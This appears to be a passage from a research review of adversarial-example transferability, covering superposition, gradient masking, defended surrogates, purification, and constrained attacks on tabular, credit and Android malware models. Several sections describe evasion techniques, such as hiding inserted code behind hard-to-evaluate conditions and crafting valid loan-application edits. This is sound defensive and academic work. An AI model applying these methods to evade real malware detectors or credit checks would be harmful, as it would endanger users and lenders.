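In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy networks, each compressing 100 features into 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from one marked dip when networks stored features in opposite pairs.

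Gorton and Lewis then trained the same kinds of network on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. This made the networks more resistant to attack and reduced superposition. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the resistant ones. But the resistant networks were often harder to attack than would be expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis conclude that the arrangement of features probably matters as well as their number, which fits the dip for opposite pairs.

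Nobody can directly count the features in a real image network, so the ResNet-18 experiments used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. Reconstruction should be harder when features overlap more. The autoencoders made smaller errors on networks trained to resist larger attacks. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, images attacked with a single sign step activated 128, and images attacked with PGD activated 351.

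The PGD result fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. The single-step result is harder to explain this way, unless that attack was much less successful on these networks. The reconstruction errors are also indirect evidence, since adversarial training could make activations simpler in ways unrelated to overlap. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

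They include transfer among the phenomena that superposition can explain, and elsewhere attribute it to representations that models share. None of their experiments measured transfer, so this extends the 2022 argument without testing it.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in its favour. Each network had to pass its information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the rate at which adversarial perturbations transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%.

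They also calculated the best perturbation from the arrangement of features, and PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it. This agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the calculated perturbation is the input gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD would find with or without overlapping features. The change in transfer is better evidence. But in networks this simple, similar arrangements also produce similar gradients, so the experiment does not separate superposition from gradient alignment, though it offers a reason why the gradients are aligned.

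### Cases that separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that models trained on similar data will share weaknesses, so ordinary transfer rates are not evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ in cases where only one of the proposed causes is present.

The classifier with the score x₁ + 40x₂ is easy to attack even though its two features have two dimensions and don't overlap. Superposition therefore cannot be the only cause, and Stevinson and colleagues call it sufficient but not necessary. Predictive features cannot explain why the toy networks are vulnerable when features occur independently, because the features then carry no information about one another. An attacker can still distort the network's reading of one feature by changing the others, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this weakness can remain even with unlimited training data. Nakkiran's black and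 white images fit neither account well, since the network there had only one real feature to learn and became vulnerable by fitting wrong labels.

The relabelling experiment favours the predictive-features theory, which predicted the result. Gorton and Lewis attribute the result to adversarial perturbations encoding interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on real images. This may be right, but a new network could presumably learn from those combinations only if it arranged its features in much the same way. Superposition therefore also predicts that networks trained on the same images but with different arrangements should learn little from each other's relabelled perturbations. If they learned just as much, the information would have to lie in features of the data that do not depend on how a network stores them.

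Another test is to widen the network. If interference causes most of the vulnerability, giving the same features more dimensions should make the network harder to attack. If the cause is a brittle but useful feature, the wider network will still use it, because ignoring it would lower accuracy. Experimenters would have to check that the wider network had not used the extra dimensions to represent more features.

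For ordinary image classifiers, the evidence for shared predictive features is currently stronger than the evidence for superposition. The relabelling experiment used full-sized networks and real photographs, while the large change in transfer that Stevinson and colleagues attribute to superposition came from synthetic data.

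## How defended models change transfer

Most of the victim models discussed so far were undefended. Some defences change which features a victim relies on, so perturbations made on ordinary surrogates may stop working. Others don't change the features and only make the victim's gradient harder for an attacker to use.

### Masked gradients

Gradient masking means hiding or flattening the victim's input gradient without moving the boundaries between its classes. Suppose a network gives three classes raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and its owner multiplies every score by 100. The first class's probability rises from 0.67 to almost exactly 1, which flattens the loss and shrinks the input gradient to practically zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the highest score is still the highest, so the network labels every input as before, and every adversarial example for the original network still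 works.

A transfer attacker takes the gradient from a surrogate, so they don't need the victim's. An undefended surrogate trained for the same task has a usable gradient, and adversarial examples made on it fool the masked network as often as they fooled the original, unmasked network. Defensive distillation, which the Carlini-Wagner attack defeated, hid the gradient in much the same way. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) says that early defences of this kind gave a false sense of security.

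Transfer attacks are therefore a useful check on white-box tests. A white-box attacker can also use a surrogate, so full access should never make the attacker less successful. If PGD fools a model on 5% of images and transferred examples with the same budget fool it on 60%, then at least 60% of the images have adversarial examples, and PGD missed most of them. A failed transfer attack doesn't confirm the white-box result, because the surrogate may be a poor match for the victim.

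Adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case perturbed inputs, can also mask gradients if the training perturbations are too small. *RobustBlack* recounts an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues got past such a model by doubling the attack's perturbation budget. Training on larger perturbations made the model more resistant.

### Ordinary surrogates against adversarially trained victims

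The main experiments in *RobustBlack* test adversarial training against 13 attacks that do not use the victim's gradient. The researchers first compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. All the surrogates were undefended.

The attack with momentum fooled the ordinary network on 57.77% of images and the defended one on less than 2%. The success rate of LGV, which collects surrogates by retraining a network at a high learning rate, fell from 90.11% to under 3%. Two attacks that combine surrogates with queries to the victim did little better. BASES, which adjusts the weights of ten surrogates, fell from 81.08% to 2.83%, and TREMBA, which searches among perturbations produced by a trained generator, fell from 89.56% to 3.56%. With four times the computation against the defended network, TREMBA reached only 5.24%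 and BASES did not improve.

The defended network still had many adversarial examples. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, succeeded on 43.84% of images with full access to the network. Square, which changes random squares of the image and uses the network's scores but no gradient, succeeded on 16.05%. Full access should give the best result if the gradient is usable, and it did, so these figures show no sign of gradient masking. They also show that testing a defended model only with examples from ordinary surrogates would make it look far safer than it is.

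A larger budget of 16/255 helped the attacks, but they still failed on most images against the defended ResNet-50. The transfer attacks fooled it on about 10% to 16% of images, and TREMBA fooled it on 32.67%. At the same budget, TREMBA fooled the ordinary network on 99.84%.

The researchers then attacked nine defended models, including the three strongest models suited to their tests on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. One was Swin-L, a large transformer adversarially trained with extensive pretraining and data augmentation. AutoAttack succeeded against it on 25.98% of images, while no surrogate-based attack succeeded on more than 1.26%.

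An ensemble of a defended and an ordinary network did about as well as Swin-L against AutoAttack (25.48%) but worse against transfer attacks. BASES fooled it on 4.77% of images, nearly four times its success rate against Swin-L. The researchers suspect that the ordinary member shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. Ranking models by white-box attacks can therefore be misleading about their robustness to transfer, even without gradient masking.

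### Matching the surrogate to the victim

An attacker can download defended models too. *RobustBlack* tests how much this helps by repeating the attacks with defended surrogates at the same budget of 4/255. For random resizing, it uses one architecture, WideResNet-101-2, trained with and without a defence. For BASES, it replaces the ten ordinary surrogates with defended ones. The table shows the success rates.

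| Victim | Resizing, ordinary surrogate | Resizing, defended surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, defended surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 65.95% | 15.28% | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Defended ResNet-18 | 1.51% | 13.83% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| Defended ConvNeXt-L | 0.92% | 9.74% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Ensemble | 2.79% | 7.07% | 4.77% | 11.77% |
| Defended Swin-L | 0.88% | 8.72% | 1.26% | 12.55% |

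Both attacks worked better when the surrogate and the victim were both defended or both undefended. The resizing columns are the cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. In the BASES columns, one defended surrogate was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L with the same kind of defence, and this similarity may have made Swin-L easier to fool.

Over 1,000 images, the input gradients of defended victims also aligned better with those of defended surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. The first-order account of transfer would predict this.

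LGV is a further test because retraining at a high learning rate destroys the surrogate's robustness. The retrained surrogates had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while slightly altered copies of the same defended network, made for another attack, averaged 51.54%. LGV therefore behaved as if it had started from an ordinary surrogate, fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 on 81.34% of images and Swin-L on only 1.57%.

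Fenaux and colleagues found the same pattern with nine attacks on many more victims. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, attacks built on undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended victims by an average of 2.54 percentage points, while those built on a moderately robust surrogate raised it by 9.00. Against undefended victims, the undefended surrogates were more effective, raising error by 71.43 points compared with 20.85 for the robust one. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with undefended surrogates added 4.61 points, and the best with defended surrogates added 17.19. Benchmarks that use only undefended surrogates therefore underestimate the risk to defended models.

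They also report that once a surrogate is defended, its degree of robustness hardly affects transfer. Across the ten surrogates they tested, the correlations between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. Ten models are too few to tell whether correlations of that size are due to chance or a real effect.

If matching helps, an attacker benefits from knowing whether the victim is defended. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the owner may sometimes use an undefended model and keep the choice secret. In 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, secrecy reduced the attacker's success, but only by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. So small a gain would rarely justify the other risks of using an undefended model.

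### Purification

A purification defence leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean its input. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture to drown out any perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into realistic images step by step, and passes only the result to the classifier. To attack the whole system directly, an attacker has to compute gradients through all the cleaning steps, which takes a lot of memory, and some purifiers provide no gradient at all.

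DiffPure looked state of the art in white-box tests, but Zhao and colleagues found that it is vulnerable to transfer attacks. Transfer tests are meant to reveal this kind of failure. The result doesn't prove that gradient masking was the only cause, because purification both changes the input and makes the gradient harder to compute.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked purification defences with PGDTransfer, which runs PGD through a surrogate purifier, DDIM, so that the perturbation is optimised to survive purification. At a budget of 4/255, the examples transferred to other purifiers, including DiffPure. DiffPure visibly changed the altered images, but the adversarial effect remained. The attacker needed no gradients from the victim's purifier, but did need to suspect that the victim used a purifier.

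*RobustBlack* cites a similar result for query-based attacks. Preprocessing unknown to the attacker made these attacks seven times less effective, but attacks designed to account for it easily overcame it. Simpler preprocessing may protect even less. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports that JPEG compression, blurring and random resizing did poorly in tests against transferred examples and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

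### Slightly robust surrogates

Defended surrogates can also improve attacks on undefended victims. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used publicly released ResNet-50 models, adversarially trained with different L2 budgets, as surrogates. They made targeted examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 300 steps, a logit loss and a max-norm budget of 16/255. The table shows how often four undefended victims classified these examples as the target class. CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

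| Surrogate's training budget | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour picture, changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level. Training with this budget still nearly doubled the targeted transfer rate on VGG-16 and raised the rate on ViT more than eightfold. Transfer to convolutional victims peaked near this budget and fell at larger ones, while transfer to transformers peaked at a budget closer to 1.

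To look for a cause, Springer and colleagues altered each image until the surrogate's second-to-last layer represented it almost the same way as a chosen photograph. They then compared the victim's representations of the altered image and the photograph. With VGG-16 as the victim, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 for one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 for one trained at 5. This supports their view that attacks on slightly robust surrogates alter many shared features instead of a few fragile ones. A very robust surrogate probably does not use many of the features that ordinary victims rely on, so the attack leaves those unchanged.

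The peak in transfer success disappeared when the victim was also adversarially trained. Examples built on ordinary surrogates almost never made victims trained with an L2 budget of 3 predict the target class, and success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

### When defended surrogates win everywhere

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with a max-norm budget of 2/255. They used four of the smaller models as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims. They compared these with ordinary versions of the same architectures. Their attack combines momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black picture to the real one. The table gives the victims' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet pictures, with an attack budget of 16/255.

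| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Defended victims |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Defended | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Defended surrogates did better against both kinds of victim, by about 6 points against ordinary victims and 35 against defended ones. Ordinary surrogates could do better when the two networks were closely related, because attacking a fragile feature works well if the victim is likely to share it. An ordinary EfficientNet-B0 cut the accuracy of an ordinary EfficientNet-B7 to 14.35%, while a defended EfficientNet-B0 cut it to 22.90%. Ordinary surrogates also did better within the DenseNet and ViT families.

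Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an object. In a picture of an ostrich, the defended DenseNet-121 gave most weight to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one gave most weight to feather texture and patches of background. Their suggestion would explain why adversarial examples made on one defended network are so good at fooling another, though a few pictures of this kind are weak evidence for it.

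The results for ordinary victims still seem to conflict with those of *RobustBlack* and Fenaux and colleagues, where defended surrogates did much worse. The attack budget may explain much of the difference. Those two studies allowed changes of 4/255 on ImageNet, the budget at which RobustBench measures resistance, so many perturbations probably failed to fool even the defended surrogate. Awad and colleagues allowed eight times the change their surrogates were trained to resist. Springer and colleagues used 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the same budget and found that an adversarially trained Swin-B was a far better surrogate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Changes that large can alter even the sturdier features that a defended surrogate uses. The strength of the defence probably matters too, given the peak that Springer and colleagues found.

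Awad and colleagues call the effect a paradox because an owner who publishes a defended model also gives attackers a better surrogate. The risk is real, but their attack budget was large. At a smaller budget of 4/255 in *RobustBlack*, attacks built on defended surrogates fooled defended victims on at most about 14% of images, so adversarial training still protected the victims from most transferred examples.

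### What robustness costs

In *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained versions of the eight victim architectures averaged 64.3% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary versions. The loss ranged from about 8 points for EfficientNet-B7 to 18 for NASNetLarge. Adversarial training may not account for all of the loss, because the ordinary versions used pretrained weights from TensorFlow's collection, while the defended convolutional networks were trained without extra data augmentation.

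Fenaux and colleagues report a smaller gap on ImageNet, with averages of 75.78% for undefended models and 71.66% for defended ones, but the two groups contain different architectures. *RobustBlack* argues that very large models with extensive augmentation no longer lose ordinary accuracy. If so, defending them may require more computation instead. Swin-L has 197 million parameters, nearly eight times as many as ResNet-50, and its defence also relies on extensive pretraining.

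Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes eight gradient computations per parameter update, compared with one in ordinary training. Awad and colleagues used free adversarial training, which needs less computation because it gets the input gradient and the parameter gradient from the same computation and uses them to update both the perturbation and the network. They repeated each batch four times, so each pass through the data still took about four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

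Purification shifts much of the computation to the time of use, since DiffPure must add and remove noise for every picture it receives. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* reports that DiffPure resisted transferred examples slightly better than the paper's own defence, but lost more ordinary accuracy and needed considerable time and computing power.

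It also needs a diffusion model suited to the data. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 89.45% on CIFAR-10 but 69.0% on CIFAR-100 images cleaned by the same purifier, which was trained on CIFAR-10. Some of that drop may be because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. But an owner with unusual images may have to train a new diffusion model, which is expensive and especially hard with a small data set.

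## Inputs that are not pixels: feature space and problem space

Attacks on photographs assume that an attacker can write almost any numbers into the model's input. This is nearly true for a picture, because the picture is the input. To raise one pixel by three levels, the attacker edits that pixel and saves the file, and no other pixel has to change with it. A malware detector or a credit model also receives a list of numbers, but the attacker can't submit the list. They submit a program or a loan application, and the operator's software computes the numbers from it.

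### From object to vector

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. A feature map φ turns an object z, such as an Android app, into the vector x = φ(z) that the classifier receives. For instance, the malware detector DREBIN checks an app against a long list of permissions, web addresses and other components, and records 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent.

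An attacker who has computed an adversarial vector x + r needs an object z′ with φ(z′) = x + r. The feature map φ usually has no inverse, because many objects can share a vector. DREBIN, for example, assigns the same vector to two apps with the same listed components, whatever the rest of their code does, so the vector doesn't determine which program the attacker should write.

Other vectors correspond to no object. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. One feature records whether a page uses the "mailto" function, so it can only be 0 or 1, but in one altered record it is 0.5. This breaks a structure constraint, the paper's term for a limit on the values of a single feature. In the same record, 100% of the page's links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each value is possible by itself,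 but together they break a relation constraint, because an empty link leads nowhere.

Even without an inverse, a gradient attack is possible if φ is differentiable, because backpropagation can carry the gradient through φ to the object. Pierazzi and colleagues describe attacks on deep image networks this way, treating the network's internal values as features. But most software features are counts or presence checks, which provide no gradient to follow. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, therefore consider standard white-box attacks such as the fast gradient sign method impossible to apply directly to a program file.

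### A loan with linked fields

Loan records show the difficulty with only a few numbers. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, prepared data from Lending Club, an online lending platform, with 47 features per loan. They treated 19 features as fixed because Lending Club controls them, and identified ten relations that every real record satisfies. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reuses the same ten. One of them determines the monthly payment I from the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

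I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly payment of 332.14. Suppose a credit model treats high payments as risky, and an attacker finds that lowering this one to 222.44 would change the model's decision. If the attacker changes only the payment field, the result describes an impossible loan, because repaying 10,000 in 36 months takes 277.78 a month even with no interest.

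An applicant who still needs 10,000 can get the payment down to 222.44 by asking for 60 months. That is a real loan, but the longer term may count against the applicant. Suppose the model's risk score rises by 0.01 for each unit of payment and by 0.02 for each month. The impossible record would lower the score by 1.10. In the real application, the smaller payment also lowers the score by 1.10, but the 24 extra months raise it by 0.48, so it falls by only 0.62. If the model instead added 0.05 per month, the score would end up 0.10 higher than for the original application.

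The applicant could also lie. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) study applicants who alter self-reported details, and confine their attacks to features an applicant can change. An applicant can enter an invented income on a form, and it works if the lender doesn't check it, but an invented payment is easier to catch because the lender can calculate the right one. Attacks therefore need to be confined to editable fields, but that restriction alone doesn't keep linked fields consistent.

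### Four constraints on a real edit

Pierazzi and colleagues compared attacks on images, sound, text, PDF files and several kinds of software. They concluded that anyone designing an attack on real objects should specify four constraints. The table shows these constraints for a typical image attack and for their own attack on Android malware detectors.

| Constraint | Photograph | Android malware |
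|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: what the attacker can change | Any pixel, in whole levels from 0 to 255 | Adding code taken from real, harmless apps |
| Preserved meaning: what must stay the same | The correct label, protected by a limit on the norm | The malicious behaviour |
| Plausibility: whether the result looks genuine to a person | A change too small to notice | Realistic code in an app that installs and starts |
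| Survival of preprocessing: which automatic cleaning the change must withstand | Often not considered | Removal of redundant code and broken references |

For a photograph, limiting a single number, the perturbation budget, keeps the meaning intact and the image plausible. No such number exists for a program, because changing one instruction can stop it working, while adding thousands of instructions that never run does not change its behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved meaning by a set of tests that both versions must pass.

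Preprocessing defeats some attacks that meet the other constraints. One earlier attack on Android detectors added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a defender could detect and delete permissions that the code never used. Another attack padded programs with operating-system calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes, and a defender can filter these out before classification. When Quiring and colleagues disguised the authorship of source code, they left its layout unchanged because a defender can easily standardise tabs and spaces.

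The Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues meets all four constraints. The attacker finds a feature that the detector associates with harmless apps and locates the code responsible for it in a real app. A program then extracts that code, along with the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs, and inserts it all into the malware. The program places the inserted code behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, which preserves the malicious behaviour. An ordinary clean-up tool would delete code that can never run, so the attacker writes the condition so that its value is hard to work out without running the app.

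### Side-effect features

That procedure adds more than the feature the attacker wanted. A call to the operating system needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares them may contain further calls, web addresses or permissions that the detector also records. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as a separate vector η. If T is the edit and r the perturbation that the attacker intended, the classifier receives

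φ(T(z)) = x + r + η

In the loan example, r lowers the payment by 109.70 and the side effect η adds 24 months. Side effects come from the requirements for a valid object, not from the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker. Changing a photograph's pixels has no side effects, so η is zero.

Side effects are also hard to predict, because the same piece of code may have different side effects in different programs. Pierazzi and colleagues estimated them by inserting each piece into a nearly empty app and recording which features appeared. They discarded any piece whose features looked malicious overall, even if the wanted feature looked harmless.

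"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" compares side effects to the projection step in PGD. Under a max-norm budget, that step clips each pixel separately. But no formula describes the region of possible programs, which may consist of separate pieces, so an attacker usually has to search for a valid program near the desired feature vector.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when such a search can succeed. First, an attack on the real object can exist only if some perturbation of its vector, within the known limits on the features, also fools the model. Second, if the attacker can make every permitted change to the vector exactly through a valid edit to the object, then a successful perturbation of the vector guarantees a successful attack on the object. Photographs nearly meet this second condition, but the loan does not, because no application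 can change the payment without changing another feature.

These obstacles affect both white-box and transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the edit must also work on a model the attacker has not seen, and several properties of structured data make that less likely.

### Fewer features to add up

An image attack adds up many small changes. In a linear model with n inputs, these can move the score about √n times as far as random changes of the same size, or about 388 times as far for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A loan record with 47 features, 19 of them fixed, has only 28 that the attacker can edit, so the factor falls to √28, or about 5.3. Relations between the fields restrict the attacker further.

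By the same arithmetic, a weak gradient alignment is less useful when the input has few features. On a photograph, an alignment of 0.1 between surrogate and victim is about 39 times the typical alignment of a random direction. With 28 features, a random direction has a typical alignment of about 0.19, so a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 would be no better than a guess.

An attacker can't make a small change to a feature that takes only a few values, such as a permission, which is either present or absent. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) notes that discrete features greatly reduce the acceptable changes to malware, and that valid edits may not affect what the detector measures.

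The shortage of editable features is a serious obstacle for loan records but not for all structured data. Simonetto and colleagues also used network traffic records with 432 editable features out of 756, and Windows programs in which they held only 88 of 24,222 features constant. With the Windows data, the bigger difficulty is making a program that has the desired feature values.

### Valid edits may point elsewhere

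Restricting an attack to valid edits can make two models disagree about which changes lower a score. In the loan example, one credit model adds 0.02 to the risk score per month of term and the other adds 0.05. An attacker could use the first as a surrogate for the second. If payment is measured in hundreds and term in steps of 24 months, the models' gradients are (1, 0.48) and (1, 1.2). The cosine between them is 0.91, far higher than for most pairs of image networks. An attacker who could edit payment and term freely would lower both, and both risk scores would fall.

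No applicant can do that while borrowing the same amount at the same rate, because a shorter term means a higher payment. The valid edit lowers the payment and extends the term, which reduces the surrogate's score by 0.62 but raises the victim's by 0.10. When only some edits are possible, the two models need to align along those edits, and they can fail to do so even if they agree closely over the whole feature space.

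Requiring valid inputs can also weaken the attack on the surrogate. Simonetto and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD, then used a solver to look for a nearby record that satisfied the constraints. Either the repaired record no longer fooled the model, or the solver found no solution within the budget. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the strongest attack on real objects can never fool a model with more confidence than the strongest attack on vectors, because it has fewer options. A repaired example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary has the same weakness as the minimal perturbations of 2013, which often did not cross the victim's boundary.

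An attacker can lose less by including the constraints in the search from the start. Simonetto and colleagues turned each relation into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies it. For the payment relation, the penalty is the difference between the payment field and the payment the formula gives, so the impossible 36-month record has a penalty of 109.70 before any rescaling. Their modified PGD maximises

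L(θ, x + r, y) − the sum of the penalties

and uses a separate repair step for relations whose penalties have an awkward shape. This approach has trouble when there are many relations. The network traffic data had 360, and the slopes of their penalties pointed in different and even opposite directions, which left the attack without a useful step. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives the constraints adjustable penalty variables, so that the attacker can enforce some more strictly than others.

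Someone also has to know the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues use database software to find combinations of values that almost never occur in real records, and treat these as forbidden. The search produces impossible records if the rules are too loose and misses attacks that would have worked if they are too strict. A robustness test on vectors can therefore understate or overstate robustness, even when the search works perfectly.

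### Different measurements of the same object

The theory of aligned gradients compares two models at the same input vector. This is nearly always possible with image classifiers, which start from the same pixels apart from differences in size or cropping. Two malware detectors, however, may share no features. One may examine a program's code without running it, while another records what the program does when it runs. The Android attack inserts code that never runs, so it can change the first detector's input vector but should not change the second's. Better gradient alignment cannot help an attack if its edits don't change the target model's features.

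In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attack detectors that read the sequence of API calls a program makes, meaning its requests to the operating system and other software. They explicitly assume that the victim also uses API calls, although their surrogate may have a different structure. Models that use API calls can still encode them differently. One of the two detectors in the study uses the values that a program passes with each call, while the other splits the call's name into parts, so that RegCreateKeyExW, for example, becomes an action ("create") on a particular kind of object.

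Features recorded at run time can also vary, because the same program may behave differently each time it runs. An edit that hides one recorded sequence may fail on the next. Digregorio and colleagues therefore run the malware several times and compute the edit for either the longest sequence or several sequences together. The second method resembles averaging an image attack over randomly resized copies, since both are meant to find a change that works despite variation in the input.

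### Thresholds instead of slopes

Many models for structured data are random forests. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier work that found them the most effective for detecting malicious network traffic, malware and phishing, and among the most effective for credit scoring. A forest's output stays constant until a feature crosses one of its thresholds. If a tree tests whether the payment is below 250, reducing it from 332.14 to 251 doesn't change the result of that test, but reducing it to 249 does.

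The modified PGD of Simonetto and colleagues needs a gradient, so it can't attack forests. They attacked forests with a genetic algorithm, which makes many altered copies of a record, keeps the most promising ones and recombines them. The algorithm needs the model's scores, so an attacker without access to the victim model can run it only on a surrogate forest. The attacker could also compute the perturbation on another kind of model and hope that it crosses the forest's thresholds. This worked for Demontis and colleagues on handwritten digits, where the attack could change almost every pixel, but a loan application with a few editable fields offers far fewer chances to cross a threshold.

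### When no valid edit works

An undefended image network almost always has an adversarial example within the usual budgets, because the attacker has so many pictures to choose from. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels. Suppose instead that a lender offers amounts from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 100, over either 36 or 60 months, and verifies everything else. An applicant can then submit only 182 different applications. The lender can run all of them through the model, and if the model rejects every one, no adversarial example exists for that applicant and no surrogate can help. Rullo makes the same point about malware, where a method that searches for working variants that evade a detector cannot guarantee finding even one.

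A designer can also build a detector so that no valid change to a malicious file evades it. Gimenez and colleagues observe that attackers without a program's source code can add to the program far more easily than they can remove anything. They therefore choose features that such an attacker can only increase, such as the number of file sections and imported functions, and train a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. If a malicious file scores 14 and the threshold for an alarm is 12, any edit that only increases these features leaves the score at 14 or more.

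The choice of features matters as much as the classifier. An attacker who only adds text can't lower the number of times a byte occurs, but can lower its share of the text. An attacker may also replace a system function with an equivalent, such as CreateFile with CreateFileEx, which lowers one count and raises another. Adding the two counts together gives a feature that this swap doesn't change.

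The guarantee covers only the edits that the designer listed. An attacker who has the source code can lower the score by removing imported functions. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest testing whether someone could evade such detectors by inserting a small piece of malicious code into a harmless app, rather than harmless code into malware. These detectors also tend to be less accurate, partly because the restriction stops them from treating any feature as a sign that a file is safe.

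### Changes that nobody has to overlook

Despite these difficulties, attackers on structured data often have a large advantage because their changes don't have to be small. Gimenez and colleagues argue that the size of a perturbation is irrelevant for malware, because the victim never looks at the binary code. A bound such as 8/255 per pixel has no natural equivalent for malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues found that judging a defence by how many features an attacker must change can make it look stronger than it is. They attacked a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The attack added those features automatically, and the resulting apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary version. One inserted piece of code can change many features, so a large change in feature space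 may take little extra work.

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore limit the cost of a change instead of its visibility. Their measure combines the number of features changed with the largest change in any of them, scaled to how much that feature normally varies. In the loan example, extending the term to 60 months adds about 1,390 in interest, which an applicant who would otherwise get no loan might gladly pay.

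By the first-order formula, larger changes could make up for much of the weakness in transfer, as long as the alignment is positive. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack that continues well past the decision boundary, until the malware scores like a typical harmless app. They had full knowledge of the detector, so this isn't evidence of transfer, but an attacker with a surrogate could continue past the boundary in the same way.

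A larger edit does not help if the valid edits move the victim model's score in the wrong direction. Against the credit model that adds 0.05 per month, extending the loan to 60 months raises the risk score by 0.10, and extending it to 72 months raises it by 0.43. Larger edits may also attract attention, even if nobody compares them with an original. Pierazzi and colleagues found that their attack tended to add too many permissions, so they let each inserted piece of code add at most one permission, and none that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.

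## Tables, network traffic and software

Most researchers who study attacks on structured data now consider whether the altered input could exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models for tabular data, meaning records with fixed fields such as income or packet count. All 53 measured how often the attack succeeded, and 44 considered whether the altered records were feasible. Only 15 tested whether adversarial examples transferred to another model, and 19 tested a defended model. The review left out work mainly about defences, so the figure of 19 understates how often researchers test defences. Researchers have much more evidence about how feasibility constraints affect white-box attacks than about how they affect transfer.

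### Attacks on tables before and after the rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues trained small neural networks on three public data sets: phishing pages, bank customers who might buy a product, and people with high or low incomes. They attacked each network with full access to it, then checked the altered records against about 5,000 rules mined from real data. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of altered records that the network misclassified, and the second is the share that were misclassified and also satisfied the rules.

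| Attack | Phishing pages | Bank customers | Incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100%, 0.3% | 100%, 4.9% | 100%, 3.5% |
| PGD, then repair with a solver | 95.8%, 2.3% | 30.9%, 14.1% | 65.1%, 8.5% |
| PGD with penalties for broken rules | 99.4%, 3.4% | 100%, 10.9% | 100%, 25.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 57.0%, 43.5% | 26.7%, 8.8% | 58.1%, 20.5% |
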